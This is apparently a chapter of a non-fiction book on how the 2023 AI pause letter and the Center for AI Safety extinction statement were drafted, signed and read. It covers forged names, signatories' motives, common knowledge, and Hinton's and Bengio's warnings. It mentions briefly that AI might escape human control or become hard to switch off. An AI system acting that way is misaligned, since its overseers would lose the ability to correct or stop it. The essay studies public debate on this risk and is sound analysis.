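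The forged signatures also hid real disagreement. Altman thought the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gates said the following week that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, and LeCun was a long-standing sceptic. For a short time, all three appeared to support a pause they did not want. LeCun's name would have made it seem that two of the three 2018 Turing laureates backed the letter, when only Bengio did. Altman's name was the most misleading. Nobody from OpenAI had signed by 30 March, according to Mathews, and the company had more to lose from the pause than any other. A genuine signature from its chief executive would have been far stronger evidence of danger than one from a competitor or a professor.

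The false and unverified names do not cast doubt on the signatures that mattered most to the Institute's case. The false Xi Jinping signature does not make it less likely that Bengio signed, because Mila's statement and Bengio's press conference are evidence independent of the list. The same is true for Musk, Mostaque, Marcus and, given his part in the drafting, Russell. The doubt applies to the names that nobody outside the Institute could check, and these were never the reason to take the letter seriously as a reply to those who dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

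Most people who hear that a letter has fake signatures will probably discount the whole letter, and it takes some effort to find out that the Turing laureate's signature was real. The Institute's critics could benefit from this without forging anything, by pointing to Ja Rule's name on the list.

Two months after his name was falsely added to the pause letter, Altman did sign the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which launched with a list of invited signatories. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) named him first among the leading figures who signed the statement after staying off the pause letter.

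## What a signatory agrees to

Even a genuine signature doesn't show exactly what the person agreed to, because signing a text of any length can mean several things. The published list gives only names and jobs, so readers have to guess what each person meant by signing.

Some signatories of an open letter believe every sentence in it. Reporters tend to assume this of every signatory, but they can fairly quote any line as a signatory's own view only if the assumption is correct. Others agree on balance, disliking some passages but preferring to sign. Others support the letter's request but not necessarily its reasons, as a resident who hates traffic noise might back a speed limit that campaigners want for safety. Some only want to draw attention to the subject and may think the request a poor one. If a letter warns of human extinction, a signatory who believes every sentence fears extinction,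 and one who agrees on balance probably does too. The signature of someone who only supports the request or wants press attention is almost no evidence of their views on extinction.

The pause letter is a good test of what signatories agree to, because it is long enough that they could disagree with parts of it and because two students asked people why they had signed it.

### What the pause letter asked for

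The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute also asked policymakers for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, auditing, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

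"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued for a pause mainly because laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training new systems might be important "at some point", and replied that that point had come.

The drafters put the dangers mostly as questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, or automate away all the jobs? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? A signatory can answer no to all of these without thinking any of the outcomes likely. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and the question about minds that might replace us comes closest to it.

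The request was also vaguer than it looked. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". In its answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute suggested pausing training runs whose total computation exceeded some threshold. The letter itself gives no threshold, so people signed it without knowing exactly which projects they were asking to pause.

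### Why 37 people said they signed

That spring Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories about their motives. The two were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the resulting paper, *Why They're Worried*, for a course, without peer review. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. The interviewees read and approved what the paper said about them, so it probably doesn't misquote anyone.

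Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not want one. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for a pause, and he didn't want OpenAI "to stop doing what it's doing". He signed because he saw no other way to get as much attention from the press and regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.

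Only a few signatories shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Most worried mainly about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, or the power of a few companies. The signatories agreed that companies were developing AI too fast and that the free market alone could not be trusted with it.

The Institute displays Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, among its prominent signatories, though he "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. He signed because he saw it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market. He raised the idea of regulating advanced systems as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons, but he declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted people to deal with the "clear and present danger".

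Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and its reasons were both wrong, but he signed because its main signatories could give it a public impact. His signature still looks like support for the text, which should worry anyone who treats the list as a poll of experts. We don't know how many others reasoned this way.

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, most clearly described agreeing with the letter on balance. Nobody agrees with everything in such a document, he said, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, did support the request for a pause, which he thought would be particularly wise. He also hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

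James Koppel, a software researcher whose main worry was existential risk, perhaps came closest to believing the whole letter. He argued that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humanity. But his position went well beyond the letter, since he thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all, whether after a six-month pause or later. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

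### What so small a sample can support

These interviews are good evidence that signatures on the same letter meant very different things. Vardi's case alone refutes the claim that everyone on the list believed the text, and a larger or better sample would add little to that refutation.

The replies are poor evidence of what proportion of signatories held each view. If none of the 37 contributors feared extinction but all 106 non-respondents did, then about three-quarters of the people emailed would have feared it, and the students would have heard from none of them. Nobody thinks this happened, but the replies can't rule it out. People with complicated reasons for signing may be keener to explain themselves than people who simply agreed with the letter. There could also be a bias the other way, since a professor who was embarrassed about signing might ignore a student's email.

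Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the "exceptionally small sample size" and the sampling bias. They also noted that signing already showed some sympathy with the letter, so the interviews provide no evidence about researchers who refused. Another weakness is that neither questionnaire asked how likely extinction was. Respondents instead rated whether AI would do more good than harm, and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. The finding that few shared the letter's apocalyptic fears therefore comes from conversations and open answers, and the main text gives no count.

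The early signatories may also differ from the later ones. Struckman and Kupiec say that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. Most later signatories presumably came through the news. By 5 May 2023 the Institute had reported 27,565 signatures. Struckman and Kupiec gave more than 50,000, perhaps because they included names that the Institute had not yet checked. Their 37 contributors are at most about one in 750 signatories.

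Press reports left out much of this caution. MIT News quotes *Wired*'s account of the paper, which said that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That is a fair description of the people who answered, but readers could easily think it describes everyone who signed.

### The cited researchers who objected

Some researchers who had not signed the letter found that its drafters had cited their work as support. The drafters wrote that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and cited twelve works in a note. One was Tegmark's own *Life 3.0*, and another was by Stuart Russell, whom the Institute had consulted on the text.

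On 31 March Reuters reported that four researchers, who had worked on two of the twelve, were unhappy. Three of them, Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The fourth, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said.

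Tegmark answered that citing researchers did not mean they endorsed the letter: "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." The standard is reasonable, but the *Stochastic Parrots* citation fails it, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence and the paper's authors think such language inflates what the systems can do. The defence works better for Dori-Hacohen, because if today's systems can worsen existential threats, more capable ones presumably can too. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the drafters had also cited, stood by the letter.

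The *Stochastic Parrots* team published a joint reply through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarks on synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They rejected the framing as "fearmongering and AI hype", and accused the drafters of ignoring the theft of data, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They also noted that a footnote lists eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused, as if eugenics had not already done terrible harm. Few signatories are likely to have considered this footnote, let alone agreed with it.

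Vardi signed a letter while disagreeing with almost every line, and Gebru and her colleagues refused to sign, though they agreed with several of its proposals. Winfield also signed, despite sharing a grievance with DAIR, which objected to the letter. He was angry that technology companies gave content moderators in poorer countries low pay and no psychological support, and DAIR raised the trauma of workers who filter the outputs of AI systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the quarrel over the letter encouraged people to sort researchers into two camps, one concerned with existing social harms and the other with AI that escapes control. Many people fit neither stereotype, including a good number of the signatories.

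### Length, requests and extinction

Each claim added to a letter makes a reader less likely to agree with all of it. Suppose a letter makes twenty claims and a sympathetic professor has a 95 per cent chance of accepting each one. If those chances were independent, she would have only about a 36 per cent chance of accepting all twenty. In practice, someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the others, so the true figure would be higher, but it would still fall as claims were added.

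How strongly a signature indicates fear of extinction depends on how much more likely people who fear it are to sign than people who don't. If, hypothetically, 30 per cent of those who fear extinction and 20 per cent of those who don't would sign, a signature multiplies the odds that the signatory fears it by only 1.5. A long letter with many grievances attracts people who care about jobs or propaganda, which raises the second figure. A specific demand puts off people who fear extinction but think the demand would not work, which lowers the first. Both effects make a signature weaker evidence of fear.

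Hinton, for example, was put off by the demand for a pause. Fortune (2023) listed him among the pause's critics, as he thought "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". His absence from the list of signatories did not mean he was unconcerned, since he had left Google to warn about AI.

A short text is good evidence of its signatories' views on extinction only if it mentions extinction and adds little else, as the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement does. The 2015 letter was also short, but a signature on it is even weaker evidence of the signer's view on extinction.

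### The organisers' answer

Within days of publication, the Future of Life Institute replied that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent", and that this was fine because nobody could expect consensus on such hard questions. It also said that the proposed pause could help "channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months.

Tegmark went further in September. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he told Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers", and his key goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Vardi's signature was as useful for this as Koppel's, since either showed that a respectable scientist was willing to join the discussion. Google's chief executive,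 Sundar Pichai, had said in March that the organisers probably meant the letter as a "conversation starter".

It was convenient to say six months later that a pause was never expected. In March the Institute had written that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate. But it could sincerely have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and the remark about political will shows that attention was part of the plan from the start. The plan seems to have worked, at least in part. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was alarming people on its own.

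This defence makes the names weaker evidence of what the signatories believe. An organiser who wants attention can welcome signatories who reject the letter's reasons, its request or both, but cannot then fairly offer the list as proof that these scientists believe what the letter says. The Institute came close to doing so when it excused the signatories' disagreements and, in the same answer, pointed out how many of the world's leading AI scientists had signed.

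## Common knowledge and the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The organisers wanted to persuade the public, but they also wanted worried people in AI to find out about each other.

Imagine a university department with ten AI researchers who all privately worry that advanced AI could kill everyone. None of them has ever mentioned it, so each believes the other nine think the idea is silly. Anna, one of the ten, expects that if she raised it at lunch, her colleagues would smile and perhaps hold it against her when she was next considered for promotion. She keeps quiet, which gives the other nine one more reason to think they are alone. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last for years even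 when everyone privately agrees.

Now suppose a friend tells each of the ten in confidence that all ten are worried. Each now knows that the others are worried, but doesn't know that the others know this too. As far as Anna knows, Ben may still think he is the only one worried and laugh at her to fit in with what he takes to be the majority, so speaking up is only a little safer than before.

Then the friend pins a sheet to the noticeboard with one sentence about extinction and all ten names below it, and everyone reads it together. Anna knows that Ben is worried, Ben knows that she knows, she knows that he knows that, and so on. This is called common knowledge. Anna no longer has to show she isn't mad before asking Ben how likely he thinks the disaster is. Ben can't easily laugh at her, because she can point to his name. A sceptic from the next department can ask the ten for their argument,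 which he would hardly have done with a lone eccentric.

The friend also has to collect the names in private and post them all at once. If people signed one by one on the noticeboard, the first signer would be alone, which is what they were all afraid of. The sheet would have the same effect even if all ten were wrong about AI, because it gives them the confidence to talk without giving them new evidence about machines.

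### Were AI researchers really hiding their worry?

In a 78-word preamble, more than three times as long as the statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It also wanted to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took some of those risks seriously. "Common knowledge" is a technical term in game theory and philosophy, and the Center seems to have used it in that sense.

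The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was blunter in an interview with The New York Times, calling the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He said it was a common misconception, "even in the A.I. community", that there were only "a handful of doomers". That misconception is close to the mistake the ten researchers make about each other.

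David Krueger, the deep-learning researcher who had argued with Bengio about extinction in Montreal, gave similar evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee more than two years later. He testified that for most of his time in the field, the risk of human extinction was "a taboo topic", and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Speaking up could also bring ridicule outside the field. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) described the White House press secretary failing to suppress a laugh when someone asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill "literally everyone on Earth". He wanted to know why more experts weren't weighing in.

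Hendrycks and Krueger are obvious sources, but both had a stake in the statement, and the facts only partly fit their account. Most of the researchers Krueger met in Montreal had never thought about extinction, so they had no worry to hide. A list of names may give such people a reason to start thinking about it, but that is different from creating common knowledge. Also, not every industry leader had kept quiet. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

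The signatories are better evidence. Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical 2009 panel, both signed the statement. They may have changed their minds, or been more worried all along than they had let on. *Statement on AI Extinction* is a discussion on a forum popular with people who worry about AI. In it, one supporter was heartened to see the names of the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, because none of them had been very vocal about the issue.

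### From Krueger's idea to 350 names

Krueger told the committee that he "initiated" the statement. In its newsletter a week after the launch, the Center for AI Safety said the text was "written by the Center for AI Safety". Both can be true if Krueger proposed a statement and the Center's staff drafted it, though it is unclear from either account who chose the words. In a copy of the page from 31 May, Krueger is only 53rd on the list, as an assistant professor at Cambridge.

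According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached several of the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. This order was sensible because a young researcher takes a risk if she is the first to sign a sentence about her employer's product and human extinction. The risk is much smaller if Hinton has already signed, and almost none if her chief executive has. Nobody has published the exact order of the signatures, so it is hard to tell how many employees could see such names before they signed.

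The Future of Life Institute then helped find more people to sign. Brownell (2023), in *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic, gives the example of Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in San Luis Potosí, Mexico, who had signed the pause letter. In late May he received an email from the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the most severe risks. Anthony Aguirre of the Institute confirmed to Brownell that it had contacted some people in its network because it shared the Center's goal.

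Brena learned privately from Tegmark's subject line, before the list was published, that three important people had already signed, so he would not be alone if he signed too. This also put a little pressure on him, because refusing now meant differing from Hinton and Bengio.

Brena thought about it and declined, telling Brownell, "I stayed with the feeling that something was off about this one." He considered the idea of AI wiping out humanity "anthropomorphic" and poorly founded in science. He had signed the earlier letter out of concern about jobs and personal data. He also found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after Covid-19.

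Nobody asked Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), to sign the extinction statement. He had refused when Bengio asked him to sign the pause letter, and he assumed he was not asked again "because it was clear what my position was going to be". If the organisers generally skipped people who were sure to refuse, they saved time without harming their aim of introducing worried people to each other. But in that case we can infer very little from the length of the list about what share of AI researchers were worried.

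### Twenty-two words with no remedy

Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies could still sign it. They did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He told Fortune that "people might object to small details" in a longer text.

The pause letter's demand and long list of policies had put some people off, and the Center's drafters left both out. Fortune's writer supposed that the lack of detail helped to attract Altman and other company leaders, since the statement committed them to nothing. People also dispute whether their signatures were self-serving. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies".

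Some readers asked why the drafters had not included climate change among the dangers they compared with AI. One supporter on the forum thought the omission was tactically right, guessing that many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another guessed that including it would have drawn attacks from both American parties, from the left for belittling climate change and from the right for making AI look like a similar cause. McKibben did not mind the omission. He told Fortune that having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

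### Hinton first, Altman among the "Other Notable Figures"

The Center labeled each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". The copy from 31 May lists two academics first, Hinton, who no longer worked for an AI company, and Bengio, who had never done so as his main job. The next three names are those of the chief executives Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei. Hassabis and Amodei are labeled as scientists, but Altman is not.

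The Center plainly chose the order of the names. When Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Bill Gates joined later, it placed them seventh and eighth, above the head of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. The people who had worked longest on AI extinction risk were far down the list, as they had been on the 2015 letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky appears hundreds of names below Hinton, among the "Other Notable Figures", while the podcaster Lex Fridman, who also had a research post at MIT, is 50th and listed as an AI scientist.

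The label was still useful. Readers could see from it that the musician Grimes was not listed as an expert. It also helps them interpret the boast in the Center's press release that three Turing laureates had signed. The third, after Hinton and Bengio, was Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who won the award for helping invent the method that lets strangers exchange secret messages. This great achievement gave him no special knowledge of AI, and the Center rightly put him among the other notable figures.

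### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement at launch, by Roose's count. They included more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few people from the leading laboratories. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories also included Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and the scientists behind AlphaGo and every version of GPT.

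Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to how the pause letter cited her work, also signed the statement. Its single sentence was broad enough to cover her worry about existing AI.

Yann LeCun had not signed, nor had anyone else who could speak for his employer, Meta, as the Center pointed out in its press release. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak had not signed either, though both had signed the March letter.

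People can be missing from a list for many reasons, so their absence is weak evidence of what they think. LeCun's absence was unsurprising. Musk had been warning about AI for almost a decade, so disbelief in the danger can hardly explain his. Some supporters guessed that the organisers had not asked him because he was too controversial. Readers can't tell from the list that Brena was asked and refused, while Sutton was not asked.

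Some of those who did not sign explained why. Andrew Ng, who had called the subject a distraction in 2015, wrote in *Existential Risk?* a week later that he respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". Sutton was angrier, and told Brownell that the statements were a deliberate effort to move the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can respectably express, and that he was very unhappy with it.

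He had described the organisers' aim fairly accurately. His unhappiness also points to a danger, because a public list can make it awkward to voice doubt, just as silence had made it awkward to voice worry. Ng, LeCun and Sutton were too eminent to be intimidated, but a junior sceptic at a laboratory whose chief executive had just signed might have found it harder to speak up, though there is no evidence on how many did.

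### A supporter's complaint about the missing names

The Center avoided the forged signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. Its staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact and asked for work addresses, which caused delays. One supporter complained online that, as far as he could tell, no new signatures had appeared since at least the day before the announcement. He said that if he persuaded somebody well known to sign, the person would look for their name and not find it. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy.

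Someone helping the organisers replied that new names had appeared and that more would follow within days. The team had to weed out possible fakes. They also had to decide who was notable enough, because they thought the list would have more authority if every name met a certain standard. The standard can't have been very high, since by 31 May the list included a professor of art and an assistant professor of exercise science.

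The supporter's best argument was that few academics would ever work with Hinton or Hassabis, so it would be more useful for them to know who at their own university had signed. This is right if the aim is common knowledge, because Anna needs to see Ben's name, and a list limited to notable people may leave him out. The organisers' policy was better for persuading newspapers.

### What the signatories did not have to agree on

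Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert at Harvard, signed the statement, but two days after its launch he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he explained. He had read the sentence as putting AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

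Schneier's case shows that a 22-word statement can be read in two ways, and that a careful reader can pick the wrong one. He is the only signatory known to have said at the time that he misread it. There may have been others, since people who regret a signature don't usually write about it, and nobody interviewed these signatories as two students had interviewed those of the pause letter. Still, most people who sign a sentence about the risk of extinction presumably think the risk exists. A few misreadings also do little harm to common knowledge, because Anna can still raise the subject at lunch if one signatory in ten misunderstood the statement.

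The signatures do not show how large a risk the signatories had in mind. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone who believed in that chance could reasonably call reducing it a global priority. That person and someone who put the chance at one in two could both sign without hesitation, but they would disagree about almost every practical question, such as whether to close the laboratories.

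Signatories also did not have to say when they expected the danger. Schneier agreed with three critics of the statement, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. They concluded that more urgent harms deserved more weight. Their claim about the signatories was a guess, but the organisers could not use the statement's text to refute it.

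The sentence also does not specify how AI would kill everyone. In an email to CBS MoneyWatch, which Bova summarised for Entrepreneur, Hendrycks listed AI-designed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, dangerous misinformation spread worldwide, and a growing dependence on AI that could make it hard to switch off. In the first case people use AI to kill, and in the last they lose control of it, but it is hard to see how misinformation would kill everyone by itself. Hendrycks was describing "societal-scale risks", a wider category than extinction, and some signatories may have had that category in mind too.

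The signatories differed most over what to do. The week before the launch, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation between the leading AI companies, more technical research and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Altman also supported government licences for the most advanced models. These measures would have let OpenAI keep building such models. When Krueger testified in Ottawa, he called for governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, and suggested that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. His views may have hardened since 2023, when he and Altman signed the same statement.

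## Why Hinton and Bengio were put at the front

The three future Turing laureates were listed eleventh to thirteenth on the 2015 letter, and eight years later two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, headed the extinction statement. The 2018 award had made them better known, but the organisers also had good reason to put them first because both had spent their careers building the technology and now said they had been wrong not to worry about it.

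Anyone who hears an alarming claim may ask what the speaker gains from it. Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, which makes it harder to explain as self-serving. American courts use a version of this idea. Judges are wary of second-hand remarks, but they may admit one that exposed the person who made it to a debt or a criminal charge, since people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The harm is evidence that the speaker is sincere, but hardly any evidence that the speaker is right, because somebody can sincerely admit to owing $500 and have the amount wrong. The evidence of sincerity is strongest when the speaker loses a lot and gets little in return.

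### Hinton's resignation from Google

Hinton spent more than four decades on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski devised the Boltzmann machine, a network that uses ideas from statistical physics to learn the patterns in its data. With David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, he also showed how to train networks with several layers by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition program that far outperformed its competitors, and Google bought their company for $44 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

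Hinton won the Turing Award for deep learning, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Neither prize was for forecasting or for work on keeping AI under control.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. According to Mint's *Godfather of AI warns AI systems are turning into ‘alien beings’*, he said at the time that he wanted to speak freely about the risks without corporate interests influencing him. Some later accounts make the break sound sharper. Fisher and Severini write that he quit "over fears about the future of AI", and The Independent's *Regulations needed to stop AI being used for ‘bad things’* says he resigned over concerns that "bad actors" would use the technology. But Hinton also said that Google had acted responsibly, and that at 75 it was time for him to retire. He had sold his company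 a decade earlier and was giving up the last years of a salary, so resigning was a modest sacrifice.

Admitting that he had worried too late was probably a greater sacrifice for Hinton. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in the week he collected the prize, the interviewer asked what he could have done differently. "I would like to have been concerned about this existential threat sooner," he said. He had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off. Few scientists use a prize interview to say they should have worried more about the work that won it. He gave half of his prize money to an organisation that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to produce safe drinking water, and the rest to a new prize in Sejnowski's name.

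Hinton's warnings have brought him attention. Reporters around the world want to interview a Nobel laureate who fears the technology he helped invent, and they would have been less interested in a retired professor who was optimistic about it. He probably didn't change his mind for the attention, since he was already one of the most cited scientists alive, but it has grown since 2023.

### What the 10 to 20 per cent rests on

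In Stockholm, Hinton argued that researchers are making things more intelligent than people. He thinks nearly all the leading researchers expect this to happen, though they disagree about when. The only good example he can find of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He adds that this control took a lot of evolution to develop, and that the gap in intelligence between the two is small.

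Hinton rejects the common view that people can build controls into the machines because they build the machines. He replies that engineers write only the program that tells a network how to learn. The network then extracts its structure from the data, so nobody designed the result. In his view, this leaves engineers with roughly the control that parents have over a child, through reward, punishment and good example. He points out that today's chatbots learn from everything available, including the diaries of serial killers.

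This is a reason to think the risk is more than negligible, but it doesn't yield a number, and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent isn't derived from it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI extinction, quotes him saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk of the existential threat is "more than 50 percent". It leaves out his explanation, in the same answer, that he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 per cent takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

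Hinton's famous estimate is his own opinion, lowered substantially to account for his colleagues' doubts. That is a reasonable way to treat disagreement, but anyone who combines his figure with other researchers' estimates is partly counting those researchers' views twice.

Hinton has never claimed that his estimate of the risk is precise. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* reports that he called it "just a wild guess" and was confident only that the chance of AI taking control is very likely above 1 per cent and below 99. In NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* he says that 10 per cent seems "not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody knows how to give a sensible one. He has even attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament. Fisher and Severini quote him as saying that he worries because he is "mildly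 depressed".

The press has been less careful with the figure than Hinton has been. In December 2024 Common Dreams reported it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. By September 2026 the BBC was asking him about a chance above 10 per cent, possibly within one decade. PPC Land applied the same range to AI taking control, and Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, applied it to the collapse of society, neither of which is the same as extinction.

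Common Dreams also reported that Hinton thought the odds were rising. According to Eleftheros Typos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the same radio interview, Hinton first said not really when asked whether he had revised his estimate. Sajid Javid, the former British finance minister hosting the programme, then suggested that it was, if anything, going up, and Hinton agreed.

### Bengio's change of mind

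Bengio's change of mind is easier to verify because other people have described his earlier scepticism. Krueger remembers arguing with him by email in Montreal, and *Popular Science* reported his 2015 complaint about fear-mongering and "crazy people".

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by March 2023 Bengio had signed the pause letter and was defending it to reporters. He said that year that he had spent weeks asking people, "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry", because he would be much happier if they succeeded, but that none had. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 per cent. In August 2023 he published an essay on his website about how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and how easy it is to avoid thinking about it. His account is consistent with Krueger's memories of the lab.

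Warning about AI was harder for Bengio than for Hinton in one respect, because Bengio kept his job. His institute, Mila, attracts students and money because people expect good things of AI, and he had to go on working there beside colleagues who thought he was frightening the public without good reason.

Bengio's interests have changed since then. After the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in November 2023, the British government asked him to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts. About 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The job suits someone both camps will talk to, because the chair has to set out disagreements fairly and the report makes no policy recommendations.

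In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether another AI's planned action is dangerous. LawZero started with roughly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, who had paid for the 2015 conference and organised the letters.

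Bengio now leads LawZero, an organisation that raises money because people think AI is dangerous. Sceptics can therefore call his warnings self-interested, which would have been absurd in March 2023. The accusation is not very strong, because anyone who sincerely believed in the danger would want to work on it, and a man with his record could have raised far more for a commercial laboratory. But his 2023 signatures are better examples of testimony against interest than anything he has signed since LawZero opened.

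Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are also less independent than they look. The two have known each other for decades, and both spoke out within a few months of the same product launch. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one man's opinion, but weaker than if two strangers had reached the same conclusion.

### The "godfather of AI"

Newspapers almost always introduce Hinton as the godfather of AI. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) notes that the British press is fond of the label, and the Romanian Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* uses it in the headline. Most readers have never heard of him, and "co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award" would mean little to them.

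Calling Hinton a "godfather of AI" also presents his warning as that of a man afraid of what he made. Readers find the warning persuasive because he seems to be speaking against his own interest, even before they learn what he gave up or what he thinks. A researcher who had worried about AI since 2005 might know the arguments better, but that person's continued worry would make a poor headline.

In a documentary that Știrile ProTV describes, Hinton tells the filmmakers that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it for the cause.

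The title "Godfather of AI" is a problem because it follows Hinton outside his field. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* applies it to a judgement about the US president, on which 40 years of work on neural networks give him no special authority. In the same interview he objected that superintelligence already has a clear meaning, which he is qualified to judge, and both remarks reached readers under the same title.

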